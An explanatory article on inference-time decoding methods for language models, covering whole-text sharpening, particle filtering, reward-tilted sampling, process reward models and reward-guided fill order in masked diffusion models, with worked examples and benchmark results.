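Sharpening whole texts can have the opposite effect to lowering the temperature. Suppose an answer can open with A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4). A has six equally likely endings, so each complete text that opens with A has a probability of 0.1. B has only one ending, so its complete text has a probability of 0.4.

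At α = 2, sharpening only the opening gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the probability of A rises to 0.69. Sharpening whole texts instead gives A a weight of 6 × 0.1² = 0.06 and leaves B's at 0.16, so the probability of A falls to 0.27.

| α | Probability of A, each token sharpened | Probability of A, whole texts sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
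| 4 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

Sampling at a low temperature adds up the probabilities of an opening's possible endings and then sharpens the total, so it favours an opening with many mediocre endings. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts raises each ending's probability to a power before adding them up, so it favours an opening that leads to one very likely text. Karan and Du argue that this suits reasoning, where a wrong step can look likely because it has many possible continuations, even if none of them is very likely.

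### A sampler for masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model can reach the same text by filling the blanks in many different orders, so computing the probability of a complete text is impractical. Fang and colleagues instead correct the probabilities one token at a time. For a given blank, the exact weight of a token v is

p(v)^α × S(v)

where S(v) is the sum, over all ways of filling the remaining blanks after v, of their probabilities raised to the power α. In the example with α = 2, S is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 after A and 1 after B. The weights are then 0.36/6 = 0.06 and 0.16, which again give A a probability of 0.27.

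The exact sum has too many terms to compute, so the decoder fills in v, runs the network once and treats the remaining blanks as independent. This makes S a product over the blanks, but it ignores how the blanks depend on each other. If the remaining blanks could hold "Paris, France" or "Rome, Italy" with equal probability, the true S at α = 2 is 0.5, while the approximation gives 0.25.

The decoder then fills the blank as follows:

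1. Sample a token at a temperature of 1/α.
2. Sample several more candidates in the same way, and estimate S for all of them in one batch.
3. Go through the candidates in turn. Replace the current token x with the candidate y with probability min(1, S(y)/S(x)).

With openings A and B, the decoder accepts every move from A to B but only one in six moves from B to A. If it considered enough candidates, it would choose A 27% of the time.

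In the main tests with LLaDA, the decoder used four extra candidates per token, and all methods used a token temperature of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with 1 attempt and with 16.

| Decoder | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCR | 34.9 / 46.5 | 41.0 / 57.3 | 48.4 / 64.5 |
| Lowest entropy first | 29.4 / 60.6 | 38.7 / 67.0 | 44.4 / 75.1 |
| Random order | 25.1 / 63.0 | 19.6 / 54.9 | 27.9 / 68.5 |
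| Whole-text sharpening | 36.0 / 70.0 | 38.5 / 69.5 | 46.9 / 77.8 |

Whole-text sharpening solved the most problems with 16 attempts on all three tests. With one attempt, it beat LCR on MATH-500 and came within 2.5 points of it on the programming tests. Lowest entropy first, which has no filter and no correction for later text, also achieved much of this lead over LCR with 16 attempts. On HumanEval, the correction added only 2.5 points to the score.

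The comparison also favours the sampler by counting attempts rather than computation. Checking several candidates for each token takes several extra runs of the network, although these can be done in parallel. The simpler decoders could have made more attempts with the same computation.

The differences were smaller with a second model, WeDLM. On AIME 2025, the sampler solved 34.4% of the problems with 32 attempts and the best other decoder solved 29.2%, a difference of one or two problems out of 30. On AIME 2024, the sampler accepted more than 97% of the proposed tokens, which suggests that the correction for later text changes few choices.

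Pass@k counts a correct final answer as a success, even if the decoder hasn't found a better line of reasoning. In one example from Fang and colleagues, the task was to find a distance inside a tetrahedron and add up three numbers from the result, which gives 104. The sampler invented coordinates and got the wrong volume and distance, but the numbers in its wrong distance also added up to 104. The researchers suggest that the model had memorised the answer.

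### Samplers for left-to-right models

Karan and Du showed earlier that sharpening whole texts can help left-to-right models. These models can compute the probability of a complete text directly, so the sampler repeatedly cuts the text at a random point, writes a new ending and compares probabilities to determine whether to keep it. With α = 4, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, so sharpening whole texts accounted for less than a quarter of the gain.

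With more than one attempt, the sampler solved more problems than the model trained by reinforcement learning, and with many attempts it solved about as many as the base model. So it improved single answers without an obvious loss of exploration. It generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

Later results are less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same sampler on the newer Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, accuracy with one attempt rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, but the share of problems solved with eight attempts fell from 81.6% to 80.0%. Ten problems were solvable only with ordinary sampling and two only with the sharpened distribution. The harder AIME problems showed no consistent gain, and the share of answers that never reached a result rose from 12% to 22%. Repetitive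 text also became more common, as might be expected from a method that favours predictable text.

The same experiments suggest that a few token choices matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write an answer but replaced its token whenever a version trained by reinforcement learning preferred a different one. This changed only about 4% of the tokens, yet on 120 AIME problems it recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gained from training. With 256 attempts, the two models together solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model alone solved 61.4%.

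Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, similarly found that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a small number of high-entropy points, which tend to cluster. Their sampler therefore rewrites text near those points instead of at random positions, which saves computation where the next token is almost certain.

Particle filtering can also target the sharpened distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version for left-to-right models that ran 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's sampler and was at least as accurate in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

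### Confidence as a score for particles

*Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies particle filtering to masked diffusion models. Its decoder builds four partial answers, called particles, in parallel, each with a confidence-based rule. After each round, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probabilities of the tokens just filled in for that particle. It resamples the particles when their weights become too uneven, and finally returns the one with the highest weight.

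The weights act as a reward computed from the model's own probabilities. If the decoder sampled each token from the model's distribution at temperature 1, weighting by the token's probability would square that probability, so the particles would target the sharpened distribution with α = 2. In practice, the decoder also uses a confidence rule to choose among the sampled tokens, so it doesn't follow the sharpened distribution exactly.

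Average accuracy on two mathematics and two programming tests rose from 49.3% to 52.1% for LLaDA 1.5 and from 51.9% to 56.4% for Dream. In 28% of the blocks, the particle with the highest probability at the start no longer had it at the end. Keeping several partial answers therefore gave the decoder a chance to recover from choices that looked best only at first.

These figures measure the accuracy of one returned answer, so they don't show whether repeated runs would solve a wider range of problems. In a test of open-ended writing with a smaller model, using more particles made the text more predictable and slightly less varied. With 16 particles, perplexity fell from 46.8 to 20.5 and a measure of entropy fell from 5.33 to 5.00.

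### When sharpening loses the vote

A loss of variety can also matter in practice without showing up in pass@k. Users who can't check the answers often take a majority vote, which works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that sharpening whole texts with α = 4 made a vote among eight answers less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The largest drop was 18.5 percentage points.

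This can happen even when sharpening makes right answers more common. Suppose a model has three ways to reach the right answer, each with a probability of 12%, and one way to reach a particular wrong answer, with a probability of 21%. The other 43% is spread over many wrong answers, each very rare. The right answer wins a vote over many samples by 36% to 21%. At α = 2, the rare answers almost vanish and the right answer's share rises to 49%, but the particular wrong answer's share rises to 51%, so it wins the vote. With eight samples, the chance of at least one right answer is still over 99%.

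A fixed α also affects some problems much more than others. At α = 4, if one text's log-probability is 1 higher than another's, its relative weight grows by a factor of about 20. If the difference is 5, the factor is about 3.3 million. The same α can therefore leave the distribution of answers to one problem almost unchanged and put nearly all the probability on a single text for another.

Yang and colleagues address both problems by weighting each answer by its rank among the model's answers to that question, instead of by its raw probability. The weight rises with rank but levels off near the top, so one very likely text can't dominate the vote. They apply these weights to answers from ordinary sampling, so the vote needs no extra attempts. The weighted vote was more accurate than standard voting across their reasoning tests.

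## What reward tilting does to exploration

Decoders that follow a model's own confidence often lose variety, and advocates of reward-tilted sampling hope to avoid this. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) compare particle filtering with beam search in *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, an earlier version of *Rollout Roulette*. They argue that particle filtering makes more copies of a promising partial answer, but these usually don't replace all the others, so other answers can continue. Independent samples from the base model are a harder comparison, because none of them is dropped to make room for copies of another.

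The effect on exploration also depends on whether a decoder samples from the reward-tilted distribution exactly or approximately. With an accurate right-or-wrong reward, exact sampling never makes a right answer less likely. Particle filtering is approximate, and with a few dozen particles it can permanently lose right answers.

### What a tilt can amplify

A tilt reweights answers that the base model can already produce and adds no new ones. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates tilted distributions by reweighting a fixed pool of 8,192 answers from the base model. An answer that the model produces once in a million attempts would appear in such a pool less than 1% of the time, and if it is missing, no value of β can give it any weight.

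When rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting can multiply an answer's probability by at most exp(β). At β = 2 this factor is 7.4, so a one-in-a-million answer remains rarer than one in 100,000. Even if every other answer had a reward of 0, β would have to be about 13.8 for this answer to come up half the time.

The gain is much more useful for answers that are only moderately rare. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, a tilt of β = 2 raises this to 6.9%, and the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 68%. Tilting doesn't help at any β if the model can never solve the problem.

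Giannone and colleagues, who used entropy to weight particles, consider extra samples wasteful when the base model almost always fails, so they add information instead. Their method, particle distillation, blends the model's ordinary predictions with those it makes after reading a hint or a marking rubric, and favours particles for which the two sets of predictions agree. This improved answers to complex clinical questions by up to 26.5%, using 8 particles instead of 32 independent samples.

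Training with a KL penalty has the same limit. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but also stops valid steps with a low base probability from becoming very likely. The penalty therefore helps a capable base model but can hinder learning in a weak one.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under a KL penalty, every option open to the base model keeps a positive probability. The paper concludes that the model can't collapse onto a few outputs, but a positive probability can be negligible. At β = 20, tilting reduces the probability of an answer with a reward of 0 by a factor of about 500 million relative to one with a reward of 1.

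A strong tilt also magnifies small differences in reward, a problem that *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns about in image models. At β = 100, the tilt reduces the probability of a right answer scored 0.90 by a factor of 148 relative to one scored 0.95. A right-or-wrong reward avoids this because it gives all right answers the same score.

### When entropy rises and when it falls

A tilt can make a choice more or less varied. In the earlier choice between step A (probability 0.7, 20% success) and step B (probability 0.3, 80% success), the entropy of the first step rises from 0.61 nats to 0.68 at β = 1, because the tilt moves probability from the common step to the rarer one. As β grows further, B becomes the more common step and the entropy falls toward 0.66 nats.

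Suppose two steps are equally likely, and one succeeds 10% of the time and the other 90%. Keeping only the successful answers changes the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

For complete answers, entropy changes with β at a rate of

−Cov(ln p_β, R)

so it falls when likely answers tend to earn more reward and rises when unlikely ones do. *No Free Lunch* (2025) derives the same relation for a small update in reinforcement learning. For a single step, the chance of success takes the place of R when β is near 0. In the choice between A and B, the covariance starts at −0.11, so entropy rises. With two equally likely steps it starts at zero, but the entropy is already at its maximum and can only fall.

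A decoder's entropy can fall without the decoder losing useful options. Suppose a model picks its main opening 50% of the time, and that opening succeeds 60% of the time. It picks a rarer opening 1% of the time, which succeeds 50% of the time. It also picks each of 49 other openings 1% of the time, and these never succeed. The table compares the base model, a decoder that picks all 51 openings equally often, and a reward tilt in the limit of large β.

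| Method | Main opening | Rarer opening | Useless openings | Entropy of opening | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 1% | 49% | 2.65 | 30.5% |
| Equal chances | 2% | 2% | 96% | 3.93 | 2.2% |
| Tilt, large β | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.08 | 100% |

The tilt removes almost all the entropy, but it drops only openings that never work. Sampling every opening equally gives the rarer working opening slightly more attempts than the tilt does, but wastes 96% of all attempts. A decoder that always chooses the position where the model is most uncertain has a similar weakness, since uncertainty doesn't show which options can succeed. When Bu and colleagues tried random and high-entropy decoding orders in masked diffusion models, neither reproduced the gains from reward guidance.

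Tilting keeps successful answers in their original proportions, so in the example, someone who wants to see the rarer method still has to draw about 60 answers on average. Getting more variety among them would require a reward for variety.

### How resampling loses ancestors

The tilted distribution keeps every right answer, but an optimiser or a sampler may not reach that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for training with small artificial models that choose each token based only on the previous one. The target was the base model's distribution over valid outputs. Across eight random base models, training raised the share of valid outputs from 25–42% to nearly 100%, but entropy fell towards zero. Other models of the same type could get much closer to the target than the trained models did.

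In particle filtering, resampling reduces exploration. After many rounds, all the particles may descend from one or two early ones, a problem called particle impoverishment.

Resampling reduces diversity even when the PRM scores all particles equally. If the decoder draws four replacements at random from four equally weighted particles, each original has a 68% chance of being drawn at least once, so about 2.7 of the four remain on average. Any two of the new particles have a one-in-four chance of being copies of the same original. After ten such rounds, the chance that two given particles descend from different first steps is 5.6%. With 32 particles, that chance is 58% after 17 rounds and 4% after 100.

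Resampling loses distinct particles faster when their weights are unequal. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four particles have 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01 of the total weight. The effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, is only 1.08 out of 4. There is an 85% chance that all four replacements are copies of the first particle. If that happens and the first particle contains a mistake, the decoder has no alternative to continue from.

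After resampling, the four copies have equal weights, so the effective sample size returns to 4. Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, prove that ordinary resampling always resets this number to its maximum, however many ancestors it removes. The effective sample size therefore can't show how much variety earlier rounds removed. To measure that loss, the decoder has to label each initial particle and count how many labels remain.

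### Why early overconfidence makes this worse

It is usually hard to tell from the opening of a long answer whether the ending will be right, so a PRM should give early partial answers similar, cautious scores. Giannone and colleagues tested PRMs on partial answers of 1,000 tokens to 128 MATH-500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B consistently gave scores above the actual chance of success, and a weaker PRM overestimated it even more. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) also reports that leading PRMs often overestimate the chance of success.

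One explanation is an imbalance in the training data. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that even wrong answers often contain many correct steps before the first serious mistake, so correct labels can outnumber incorrect ones. PRMs then learn to give high scores to plausible mistakes. Another likely cause is that many PRMs score steps for correctness rather than value, so a sensible first step on a hard problem can score highly even if the base model rarely goes on to solve it.

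A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident on hard problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model that judged complete answers was slightly underconfident on the training set as a whole. On the hard problems, it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were.

Resampling depends only on relative weights, so the harm comes from score differences that the early text can't justify. Some weighting formulas enlarge these differences. Suppose two openings have a 55% and a 50% chance of success, and the PRM scores them at 0.99 and 0.90. Weights proportional to the scores give the first opening a 52% share, which matches the true chances. Weights proportional to the odds, score/(1 − score), are 99 and 9, and give it 92%. This change wouldn't affect a beam search, which uses only the ranking.

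Repeated rounds can enlarge differences too. Giannone and colleagues' particle filter scores the whole answer so far in every round but doesn't divide by the previous score. If one lineage keeps a score of 0.9 and another a score of 0.8, the first is favored by about 360 to 1 after 50 rounds, whereas with the division it would be favored by 1.125 to 1. Some of the impoverishment may therefore come from the formula rather than from the PRM's overconfidence.

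### Entropic Particle Filtering

Giannone and colleagues introduced Entropic Particle Filtering (ePF) to delay this loss of variety. During the first half of the answer, the decoder checks the effective sample size (ESS) in each round. If it is no more than half the number of particles N, the decoder raises every weight to the power 1/τ before resampling, where

τ = max(1, (N/ESS) × (1 − f))

and f is the fraction of the maximum number of steps already taken. This is called annealing. A low ESS makes τ larger and the weights more even, while a larger f gradually removes the effect.

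For the four particles with shares of 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, τ is 3.3 after a tenth of the steps. The shares become 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14, and the ESS rises from 1.08 to 2.7. ePF also uses systematic resampling, which places N evenly spaced pointers along the shares instead of making N separate random draws. With this method, annealing increases the average number of surviving particles from 1.2 to 2.8.

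Annealing temporarily weakens the tilt. The decoder doesn't correct for this later, so the finished answers no longer follow the distribution that the original weights defined. Annealing may still be worthwhile if the early scores are unreliable.

An optional lookahead helps when a mistake lowers the PRM's score only at the next step. For each particle, the decoder writes one more step, has the PRM score it, multiplies the particle's weight by that score and discards the extra step. In the coat problem, "Add 20% of £80" might score 0.9, but the next step, which gives £96, might score only 0.1, so the particle's weight falls to 0.09. If "Divide £80 by 0.8" scores 0.8 and its next step scores 0.9, that particle's weight is 0.72.

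Giannone and colleagues tested these methods on AIME 2024 and 2025 using two Qwen3 models with the models' built-in thinking mode turned off. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs and over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles.

| Model and test | Best-of-N | Particle filtering | ePF | ePF with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 13.5 |
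| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 18.8 | 20.4 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2025 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 23.0 |

ePF with lookahead did best in every row, but each test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, ePF without lookahead raised the average on AIME 2025 from 19.8% to 25.1% but lowered it slightly on AIME 2024, from 21.6% to 21.0%. The largest relative gains came from low starting points. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, improved from 4.5% to 7.3% on AIME 2025, which is less than one extra problem.

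Within the range tested, ePF often needed at least 16 particles to show a clear gain, although the team says it helps most with few particles. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, ePF solved 3% of problems with two or four particles, compared with 6% for ordinary particle filtering. With 16 particles, ePF solved 20% and ordinary particle filtering solved 10%.

ePF also takes longer. With 32 particles and the same small model, it averaged 272 seconds per problem, compared with 198 for ordinary particle filtering and 117 for best-of-N. Lookahead raised this to 304 seconds but could reduce the number of particles needed. On AIME 2024, eight particles with lookahead did about as well as 32 without it. The team acknowledges that ePF can compensate for overconfidence but not for a PRM that is consistently wrong.

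Another option is to run several smaller particle filters separately, so that a high-scoring particle in one group can't replace the particles in another. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Puri and colleagues found that adding separate groups of 16 particles improved a small Llama model's accuracy more than adding the same number of particles to a single group.

### What pass@k shows about exploration

The AIME figures measure the accuracy of the one answer the PRM selects at the end, so they are only indirect evidence of exploration. Giannone and colleagues also compared the selected answers from different runs and found that ePF's varied more in vocabulary, meaning and length, though varied answers can still all be wrong.

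Ahmadi and colleagues measured exploration more directly, by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 particles was right. Their method for masked diffusion models changes resampling in two ways. It first raises very low weights to one sixteenth of the highest. It then resamples by splitting the heaviest particles, leaving most others alone and dropping some of the lightest at random. Because the surviving particles keep unequal weights, the decoder doesn't have to delete as many particles to equalize the weights.

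The table compares this method with ordinary resampling when the weights come from the model's own confidence. A lineage is all the particles that descend from one initial particle. Each cell gives the result for ordinary resampling first, then for this method.

| Model and test | Surviving lineages, out of 16 | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 1.5, MATH-500 | 2.7 / 7.0 | 54.2 / 63.6 |
| LLaDA 1.5, GSM8K | 5.2 / 10.0 | 90.8 / 94.2 |
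| Dream, MATH-500 | 1.6 / 5.4 | 44.2 / 58.8 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 1.3 / 4.7 | 49.4 / 75.0 |

Coverage also rose on both mathematics tests when a PRM supplied the weights. A better PRM alone wouldn't fix the problem, because ordinary resampling would still delete particles with low weights. The new method raises those low weights with almost no extra computation, but this slightly changes the target distribution.

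The comparison shows that gentler resampling preserves exploration. It doesn't show that particle filtering explores more than ordinary sampling, because it doesn't include 16 independent answers from the base model, which would keep all 16 lineages.

Coverage resembles pass@16, but the particles in one run aren't independent, so the usual pass@k formulas don't apply to them. Measuring pass@k for a particle filter requires repeating the whole run k times and treating the answer each run returns as one sample. Four runs with 16 particles each use about as much generation as 64 independent answers, so the filter's pass@4 is fairly compared with the base model's pass@64.

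Higher coverage also doesn't guarantee a better final answer. On MATH-500 with Dream and a PRM, the new resampling method raised coverage, but the accuracy of the selected answer fell from 49.2% to 48.2%. When LLaDA's own confidence was used both to weight the particles and to select the answer, accuracy on the same benchmark fell from 41.8% to 39.2%, although coverage rose by more than nine points. The additional correct answers often came from low-confidence lineages, which confidence-based selection tends to reject.

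Pass@k and coverage also don't show whether a decoder has lost alternative solutions. A decoder that always solves a problem by algebra and never by a diagram scores 100% on both measures. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore also counted the distinct texts among the 16 final particles. For LLaDA on MATH-500, the average rose from 6.9 to 10.5, though two texts can differ in wording and still use the same method.

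## Whether reward guidance beats confidence on the same model

Reward guidance and confidence-based decoding each have advantages in theory, so researchers have to run both on the same base model to find out which works better in practice. Even then, the comparison can easily mislead. If the reward-guided decoder runs the model more often, the extra computation may explain its lead. If the reward is also the test score, a higher score shows only that the decoder increased the reward it was designed to increase. If the researchers retrained the model to suit one decoder, the gain may come from the training.

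In one of the broadest comparisons, Bu and colleagues added a method called DPRM to nine masked diffusion models for text, images, proteins, cells, molecules and DNA.

### Tilting the order instead of the words

DPRM uses reward to choose which blank to fill next and leaves the choice of token to the model's usual sampler. It applies the Doob h-transform, the step rule of reward-tilted sampling, to positions. Let q(i) be the probability that a confidence-based decoder fills blank i next, and h(i) the expected exponentiated reward if it does. DPRM's target is to fill blank i next with a probability proportional to

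q(i) × h(i)

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 in the final figure of an answer and 0.6 in the first word of the working. A decoder that chooses in proportion to confidence starts with the figure 54% of the time. If starting with the figure leads to a right answer 10% of the time and starting with the working does so 60% of the time, then at β = 1, h is 1.17 for the figure and 2.03 for the working, and the tilted decoder starts with the figure 40% of the time.

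Changing the order in which blanks are filled produces the full reward-tilted distribution only if the updates are deterministic, meaning that choosing a blank also determines its token. Different answers then come only from different orders, so the decoder can reweight the answers by choosing the order. If the decoder samples its tokens, the full tilt also requires changing the token probabilities, which DPRM doesn't do. Suppose one blank is left, and the model gives the right figure a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. At β = 1, the full tilt raises the right figure to 0.80. DPRM leaves it at 0.6 because there is no order left to choose.

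When decoding is deterministic, reward guidance cannot produce the right answer unless some decoding order leads to it, whatever the reward.

### A table of past rewards

An exact value of h(i) would require many trial completions for every blank. DPRM instead keeps a table of past rewards. Each cell covers blanks with similar confidence at a similar stage of the answer, for example 16 ranges of confidence at each of 8 stages. When an answer is complete, the decoder adds exp(βR) to the record of every cell it used along the way. The average in a cell, μ, serves as the estimate of h for any new blank that falls into it. The score of a blank is

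ln(confidence) + g × ln μ

where g is a gate that rises from 0 to 1, so the decoder starts with pure confidence and moves gradually to reward. The gate is the product of two fractions. One follows a schedule, which in one experiment rose from 0 at training step 2,000 to 1 at step 60,000. The other is the number of records in the cell divided by 128, up to a maximum of 1. Halfway through the schedule, a cell with 64 records therefore has a gate of 0.25.

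The table below compares two blanks at β = 1. The right answer followed in 25% of past cases in the first blank's cell and 75% in the second's.

| | First blank | Second blank | Filled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8 | 0.6 | |
| Score with g = 0 | −0.22 | −0.51 | First |
| Score with g = 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.30 | First |
| Score with g = 1 | 0.13 | 0.32 | Second |

The order changes once the gate passes about 0.61. Until then, the decoder behaves like a confidence-based one.

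With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, μ lies between 1 and 2.7, so the table can never move a blank with a confidence of 0.3 ahead of one with 0.9. An empty cell and a cell in which every answer has failed both add nothing to the score, so DPRM treats a lack of evidence like bad evidence whenever other cells have earned rewards.

A more serious weakness is that the table averages over problems. A cell can have a high average because its blanks come up mostly on easy problems, even if filling them first doesn't help. The guidance works only if stage and confidence capture what makes a blank worth filling early, which differs from task to task.

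When there are many blanks, the decoder may rerank only a shortlist, typically of 8 to 64 candidates drawn according to confidence. Bu and colleagues extend the guarantee for soft best-of-n to this setting. If the decoder knows the exact values and picks from the shortlist at random with the right weights, the KL divergence between the target and its output is at most

T sinh²(β/2) / N

for T steps and N candidates. With 128 steps, 32 candidates and β = 1, this limit is 1.1, so it guarantees little at ordinary settings. It also doesn't cover the estimated rewards in the table, or the practical version that simply takes the highest scores.

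### Gains that include a change in training

Bu and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with PUMA, which trains a network on partial answers filled in confidence order. One model kept that order, and the other used DPRM in both training and decoding. The first solved 30.1% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and the second 34.5%. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.9 to 6.9 points, which accounts for variation between problems but not between training runs. Decoding with DPRM took 8% longer and needed no extra runs of the network. The reward was the probability of the correct tokens in the training text, so it differed from the test score.

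The gain seems to come from training. When Bu and colleagues decoded 512 problems both ways with the DPRM-trained model, confidence order and DPRM behaved identically. The result supports reward-guided order as a way to choose training examples, but it provides little evidence about decoding.

The second test has the same limitation. Bu and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct for 5,000 updates with DMPO, a reinforcement learning method, once using confidence order and once using DPRM. They then drew 32 answers per problem and averaged pass@k over k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

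| Test | Confidence | DPRM |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| MATH-500, hard problems | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| Countdown | 53.4 | 55.0 |
| Countdown, hard problems | 29.6 | 33.4 |

The gain on MATH-500 as a whole could be due to chance, since its interval of −0.3 to 4.5 points includes zero. The differences were larger on hard problems and with many attempts. Pass@32 rose from 47.9% to 60.0% on hard Countdown problems, which have five numbers, and from 26.0% to 36.3% on problems with six numbers.

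This pattern fits the idea that confidence order misses some routes to the answer. Late in an answer, the DPRM decoder chose blanks from the lowest confidence ranges 4.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% for confidence order. The difference is small, but on a hard problem a few low-confidence choices may be enough to reach a solution that confidence order never reaches.

### Prism: a model that checks its own drafts

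Two other tests left the language model unchanged, so they compare decoding alone. One of them builds on Prism, a search method that Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, designed for masked diffusion models. Prism needs no separate reward model:

1. Start 16 answers and fill them in for a while without dropping any.
2. Every few steps, have the model complete each draft provisionally and ask it whether the solution is correct. Keep the drafts with the highest probability of "Yes".
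3. Copy the survivors, mask some of their least certain tokens again, and let each copy continue.
4. Finish the last few answers and take a majority vote.

The "Yes" score works like a PRM's score, except that the base model produces it. Bai and colleagues use it only to rank drafts and don't sample from a reward-tilted distribution. Model calls in the table are runs of the network to fill in blanks. They exclude the checks, which would add less than 10% more runs. The figures are for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on GSM8K.

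| Method | Accuracy (%) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.6 | 256 |
| Vote among 4 | 69.3 | 1,024 |
| Vote among 8 | 82.7 | 2,048 |
| Vote among 16 | 87.5 | 4,096 |
| Prism, 8 final answers | 85.3 | 1,048 |

Prism came within about two points of the 16-answer vote with a quarter of the model calls. But when Bai and colleagues dropped drafts at random instead of by score, Prism still reached 81.6%. The score therefore accounted for 3.7 of the 17.7 points Prism gained over a single answer.

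Part of the saving comes from confidence. In its last stage, Prism fills every blank whose most likely token passes a confidence threshold, and it stops early once an answer is complete. The voting methods use exactly 256 calls per answer, so they don't seem to benefit from these shortcuts.

A separate judge did only slightly better than the base model judging its own answers. Accuracy on GSM8K was 87.4% with Qwen3-8B as the judge, 86.0% with Qwen2-7B, and 84.4% with the older Qwen-7B. Each of these judges roughly doubles the number of parameters in memory. On this test, the base model could provide most of the benefit of a general-purpose outside judge, provided that the decoder used it to evaluate the whole answer instead of reading its confidence in single tokens.

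### DPRM inside Prism

Bu and colleagues kept Prism's search and self-checks, and replaced only the confidence rule that chooses the next blank to fill. The table of rewards starts empty for each question and fills with the "Yes" scores of that question's drafts. This avoids mixing easy and hard problems, but the decoder has to collect these scores during the search. With LLaDA2.0-mini on GSM8K, the accuracy of the final vote rose from 82.41% to 83.85%, while the average number of model calls rose from 609 to 1,071. At least one of the four final answers was right for 86.6% of the problems, up from 84.6%.

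Bu and colleagues tested whether the extra computation explained the gain by giving the confidence-based version a wider search on 250 of the problems. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was right and how often at least one of the four answers was.

| Order | Top-ranked (%) | Any of four (%) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 82.8 | 85.6 | 611 |
| Confidence, wider search | 84.4 | 87.2 | 745 |
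| DPRM | 86.0 | 89.6 | 1,061 |

The wider search closed half of the gap in top-ranked answers with less than a third of the extra calls, leaving a gap of four problems out of 250. Nobody has run the confidence-based search with 1,061 calls, so this test doesn't show that reward guidance is the better use of the computation.

The baseline raises another doubt. Bai and colleagues report 66.6% for Prism, 16 points below the baseline that Bu and colleagues measured, although both used the same model and benchmark, four final answers and a similar number of calls. The gap probably comes from different prompts or different ways of extracting the answer, and it is about ten times as large as the difference made by switching from confidence to reward.

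### Questions about photographs

The cleanest test of DPRM uses LLaDA-V, a masked diffusion model that answers questions about images. Bu and colleagues filled the reward table using 128 questions, chose the settings with another 128 and tested on 509 new ones. The reward-guided and confidence-based decoders used the same model and the same number of model calls. The reward and the test both measured whether the answer was right, but the decoder never saw the answers to the test questions.

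Overall accuracy rose from 47.4% to 48.9%, but the interval for the gain runs from −0.4 to 3.7 points, so there may be no general improvement. On the 78 questions that asked for a number, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 41.0%. DPRM got seven of these right that confidence-based decoding got wrong, and it got none wrong that confidence-based decoding got right. One of the seven asked how many traffic cones a photograph showed. Confidence-based decoding wrote the digit 1 first and ended up with "10", while DPRM wrote "cone" first and then the correct number.

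This result depended on a more detailed table. When the table included only stage and confidence, DPRM lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 41.8%. It helped only after Bu and colleagues added question type, the blank's position and whether the proposed token would end the answer. The same approach gave a negative result on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

### Whether the rewards cause the gains

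DPRM's gains might come from departing from confidence order rather than from the rewards. Bu and colleagues tested this on a model that designs DNA sequences. They started DPRM from either a random or a confidence order and compared it with orders that ignore reward. The score combines several measures of the sequences and is averaged over three training runs.

| Order | Combined score |
|---|---|
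| DPRM, starting from random order | 2.13 |
| The same, using only the counts and the gate | 2.07 |
| The same, with the rewards shuffled between cells | 1.87 |
| The model's usual order | 1.39 |
| Most uncertain position first | 1.14 |
| DPRM, starting from confidence | 0.78 |
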